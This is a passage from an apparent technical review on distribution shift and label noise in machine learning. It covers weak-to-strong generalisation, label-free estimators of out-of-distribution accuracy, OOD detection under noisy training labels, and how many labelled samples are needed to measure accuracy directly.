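Distribution shift can also produce wrong labels. A radiologist used to one type of scanner may misread images from another, and a model trained on those readings would learn the mistakes. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), using a small model in place of the human annotator. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong pretrained model learns from a weaker model's labels, and researchers check whether it becomes more accurate than the weaker model.

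They measure success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (accuracy with weak labels − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with true labels, a strong model that scores 70% with weak labels has a PGR of 50%. A score of 55% gives a PGR of −25%, because the strong model does worse than its supervisor.

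Jeon and colleagues trained AlexNet, an old image network, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and had it label corrupted ones. They used those labels to train a linear classifier on the frozen features of DINO, a much stronger pretrained network. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was negative for 11 of the 19 types of corruption, but positive without the distribution shift.

This seriously limits the case for pretraining, because the strong network had good features and only its last layer was trained. AlexNet's errors depend on the image, so a classifier may learn them as a general pattern without memorising individual photographs. Freezing the features offers little protection against errors that the features can predict. More data with the same systematic errors would give the classifier more examples of them.

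The experiment doesn't test a further distribution shift, because the test images come from the same corrupted distribution as the images AlexNet labelled. In the radiology example, this would be like training a model on the misread scans and testing it on more scans from the new machine, rather than on scans from a third machine.

Jeon and colleagues' remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The strong model first trains on examples where all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each one. In most cases it gave the most weight to the best supervisor, without access to the true labels. Jeon and colleagues report improvements over the best alternative of 55% on image classification, 57% on text classification and 33% on preference alignment. The preference tests included one in which a supervisor trained on helpfulness judgements labelled answers for harmlessness.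 The method depends on the supervisors making different mistakes. If they all mislabelled the new scans in the same way, RAVEN would still treat those labels as reliable.

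## Whether performance can be checked without trustworthy labels

A hospital with a new scanner can collect thousands of images from it long before anyone has time to label them. Even without labels, the hospital can use these images to estimate a model's accuracy on them, and can flag those that show something outside the model's classes, which the model cannot classify correctly. Both checks rely on the outputs of trained models, and label noise in training changes those outputs.

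### Agreement in place of accuracy

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, replace accuracy with agreement, the share of inputs on which two separately trained models give the same answer. Measuring agreement takes no labels. They found that when ID and OOD accuracy follow a line on the probit scale, ID and OOD agreement do too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When the accuracies don't follow a line, the agreements generally don't either, so a developer who sees that the agreements fit a line poorly has reason to distrust the estimate of OOD accuracy.

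Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of ID images and 78.3% of OOD images, and another pair on 95% and 87.4%. The line through these two points has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. For a model with 92% ID accuracy, the estimated OOD accuracy is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.92) − 0.5) = 81.7%

The developer still needs labelled ID data to get the 92%, but no OOD labels.

Baek and colleagues saw this pattern only in neural networks. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* later found it in linear classifiers too, for data in which each class follows a normal distribution.

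### Ten estimators on 29 datasets

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods for estimating OOD accuracy, using 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD datasets. The datasets cover artificial corruptions, remade test sets, and changes of image style, camera or hospital. They also include the worst groups of three subpopulation-shift datasets. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and called a method effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

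The four best estimators overall were an agreement-based method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), neighbourhood invariance and COTT. ATC finds the confidence threshold at which the share of ID examples above it equals the ID accuracy, then uses the share of OOD examples above that threshold as its estimate of OOD accuracy. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model gives the same answer to altered copies of an image. COTT compares the model's predictions on the OOD data with the true labels in the ID validation set.

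| OOD dataset | Agreement | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| FMoW satellite images | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | −0.64 | 0.30 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.47 | 0.22 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
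| CelebA, worst group | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.03 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert chest X-rays, worst group | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and COTT on 18. All four methods worked on the corruptions that earlier papers had mostly used for testing. None worked on the worst groups, and on the chest X-rays three of them tended to rank the worse models higher.

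Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may explain the failures on the worst groups. For example, models trained by ERM on CelebA often classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. COTT has a further problem because it assumes that class proportions change little, while each worst group contains only one class. A perfect model would label every bird in the worst Waterbirds group a waterbird. Those predictions would differ greatly from the mixed labels of the validation set, so COTT would give the model a poor score.

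A high rank correlation doesn't mean the estimated accuracies are right. A method that estimated every model's accuracy 20 points too high would still rank the models perfectly.

### ALSA's errors in percentage points

In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) measured how much estimates differ from the true accuracy. Their method uses logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax loses information, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

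ALSA places reference points, called anchors, among the logits of the labelled ID validation set. Each anchor j has a position a_j, a strength p_j that is positive where the model tends to be right and negative where it tends to be wrong, and a value v_j that sets how fast its influence fades. The probability that the model is right on an input with logits z is

σ(Σ_j p_j exp(−v_j² d(z, a_j)²))

where d is the cosine distance and σ turns the sum into a probability. A sum of 2 gives 88%, for instance. The average of these probabilities over the unlabelled data is the estimated accuracy. If an input lies too far from all the anchors, ALSA assumes that the model is guessing.

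The table gives the average error in percentage points. COT is a version of COTT without the threshold.

| OOD dataset | ALSA | ATC | COT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a remade test set | 1.2 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100 with corruptions | 6.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| Waterbirds | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds | 3.1 | 13.6 | 5.0 |
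| Office-31, new image source | 7.8 | 41.6 | 11.4 |

ALSA avoids the very large errors that ATC makes on the last two datasets, but it isn't the best choice on every dataset. Its Waterbirds result is also less impressive than it looks, because there was little shift between the data used to fit it and the test data. Liu and colleagues fitted the anchors on the standard validation set, which, like the test set, shows each kind of bird about equally often on land and water. *ODP-Bench* used only the worst group, which is much harder.

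### How label noise could mislead the estimates

Neither *ODP-Bench* nor *ALSA* varied the noise in the training labels. *ODP-Bench* did include some models trained on datasets with natural label errors, such as VLCS, where agreement was the only effective estimator. But VLCS's test labels have the same problems, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training on noisy labels.

Errors in the ID validation labels are the easiest problem to quantify. In the agreement example, a two-class model with a true ID accuracy of 92% would score 83.6% if 10% of those labels were flipped at random. The agreement line wouldn't change, because it uses no labels, but the estimated OOD accuracy would fall from 81.7% to 68.4%. Errors that the model has learned raise the estimate instead. If a model's true ID accuracy is 87% but it scores 95% because it repeats the annotators' mistakes, its estimated OOD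 accuracy would be 87.4% instead of 73.5%.

Clean validation labels would fix that problem, but the estimators also assume that the link between a model's outputs and its accuracy carries over to the new data. ALSA requires an input with given logits to be as likely to belong to each class as it was in the ID data. Liu and colleagues accept that no method can work under every possible shift.

This assumption can fail when label noise makes models rely on a spurious feature, such as colour in the original ColoredMNIST. Two networks that classify by colour alone agree on every digit in both training and test, even though their accuracy drops from 85% to 10%. The drop can't be detected from their confidence either if they are as sure of a green digit at test as they were in training.

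Memorised errors may be easier to detect, because two networks that memorise wrong labels through different nuisance features should disagree more often when those features shift. But networks trained on the same wrong labels from the same pretrained weights could make the same mistakes. Training each network on a different half of the data would give them different errors to memorise. The roughly 400 satellite models of Sanyal and colleagues would make a good test, since their OOD accuracies are already known for both clean and noisy training labels.

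### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection usually means spotting inputs from classes the model has never learned, which is a different task from checking how well it classifies unfamiliar examples of classes it knows. For example, a classifier of cows and camels should flag a kangaroo but still classify a cow on a beach. Even a detector that separates kangaroos from cows perfectly doesn't measure how many of the beach cows the classifier gets right.

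Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 detectors that work on top of an already trained classifier. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 with either 20 or 100 classes, and on the clothing photographs of Clothing1M. They used clean labels and six sets of real noisy labels. Four of the noisy sets came from CIFAR-10N and Clothing1M, with noise rates from 9% to 40%. The other two were crowd-sourced labels for CIFAR-100, with noise rates of 26% for 20 classes and 40% for 100 classes.

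For each noisy set, they made two artificial versions with the same noise rate. One had uniform noise, and the other had class-conditional noise that confused each pair of classes as often as the real annotators had. They trained each setting three times and kept an early and a final checkpoint from each run, which gave 396 classifiers. The unfamiliar images came from seven other datasets, including house numbers, textures, satellite images and food. All the test labels were clean.

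The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC across all models fell by more than five points. The next table gives the best result for each of three detectors under real label noise. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) uses the classifier's confidence in its answer. KNN measures the distance between an image's features and those of the most similar training images. GRAM checks whether the correlations between features at several depths of the network are within the usual range for the predicted class.

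| Training labels | MSP | KNN | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 91.3% | 93.6% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 9% noise | 85.2% | 90.1% | 89.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% noise | 82.5% | 86.3% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes, clean | 79.9% | 83.3% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes, 40% noise | 70.9% | 75.7% | 76.3% |
| Clothing1M, clean | 77.6% | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| Clothing1M, 38% noise | 66.0% | 85.5% | 89.1% |

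These figures are optimistic because each comes from the best combination of network, training run and checkpoint. Detectors that measure distances between features were generally the most robust to noise. GRAM's results depended heavily on the type of network, though, and were often worse than guessing on two of the three types.

Detection depended on the structure of the noise as well as its rate. At a given rate, the three types of noise led to similar classification accuracy, but uniform noise usually harmed detection most. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that scattered errors make a classifier less confident about everything, whereas it can stay confident about the rest when errors are concentrated in certain classes or images.

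Pretraining didn't solve the problem. In a further test, networks pretrained on ImageNet were then trained on half the species in a set of bird photographs or half the models in a set of aircraft photographs, and the other half served as unfamiliar classes. Adding uniform noise to the training labels pushed AUROC towards 50%.

### Why misclassified images look unfamiliar

A classifier can be unsure because an image shows an unknown object or because it shows a known object that is hard to recognise. Low confidence looks the same in both cases. To separate them, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues calculated AUROC once for the familiar images that the classifier got right and once for those it got wrong. For a classifier with accuracy a, the overall figure is a weighted average:

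AUROC = a · AUROC_right + (1 − a) · AUROC_wrong

MSP's median AUROC on misclassified images was about 50%, so it separated the classifier's mistakes from unfamiliar images about as well as chance. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of 60% or more.

This explains much of the link between accuracy and detection that earlier studies reported. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 90% on correctly classified images and 50% on misclassified ones. If the classifier is 95% accurate, the detector's overall AUROC is 88%. If label noise cuts the classifier's accuracy to 70%, the overall AUROC drops to 78%, even though the detector is as good as before on each kind of image.

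### When higher accuracy stops helping detection

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested the link between accuracy and out-of-distribution detection while keeping the label noise, architecture and training images fixed. They ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, each trained on ImageNet with a different recipe, using eight sets of unfamiliar images. Detection improved with in-distribution accuracy (rank correlation 0.38) up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original training recipe. Above that, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose (−0.08).

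The decline means that a developer can't assume higher accuracy will improve detection, though it is too weak to show that better classifiers are generally worse at detection. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation, including Mixup, compresses the network's features and makes those of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Networks trained on noisy labels often fall below the turning point, so methods that restore their accuracy may still improve detection.

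Detectors also differ in what they are good for. The table gives average AUROC across the 56 networks.

| Detector | Correctly classified against unfamiliar | Misclassified against unfamiliar | Correctly classified against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

GRAM detects unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the classifier gets the familiar ones right, but it gives no information about which familiar images the classifier gets wrong. MSP is much better at finding those mistakes. A hospital that wants to catch both unknown conditions and misread scans would need more than one score.

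### What a few hundred labels buy

A small random sample from the new setting, with careful labels, measures OOD accuracy directly. If a model gets a share a of n labelled examples right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/n)

With 400 labels and 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 3.9 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so 100 labels give a margin of 7.8 points and 1,600 give 2.0.

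OOD labels are costly, as Baek and colleagues point out, but measuring accuracy on 400 randomly chosen labelled examples compares well with using the estimators. The average error is about 1.6 points when the true accuracy is 80%, and at most about 2 points at any accuracy. ALSA's average error was below 2 points on only four of the ten image and text datasets it was tested on. Measuring accuracy on a labelled sample also requires no assumption about the kind of shift or the noise in the training labels.

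The new labels have to be right, because a larger sample doesn't remove the bias that labelling errors cause. Rare groups also need their own samples. If a group makes up 5% of the data, 400 random examples will include only about 20 from it, and the margin of error for that group at 80% accuracy is 17.5 points.

Choosing between two models can take far fewer labels, because examples on which they agree don't affect the difference in their accuracies. Suppose two models disagree on 200 of 2,000 unlabelled images. Labelling only those 200 gives the same difference as labelling all 2,000, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, compared with about 4.4 points for 200 images chosen at random. These labels can show which model is better on the new data, even where ID accuracy ranks the two in the wrong order, but they can't show how accurate either model is.
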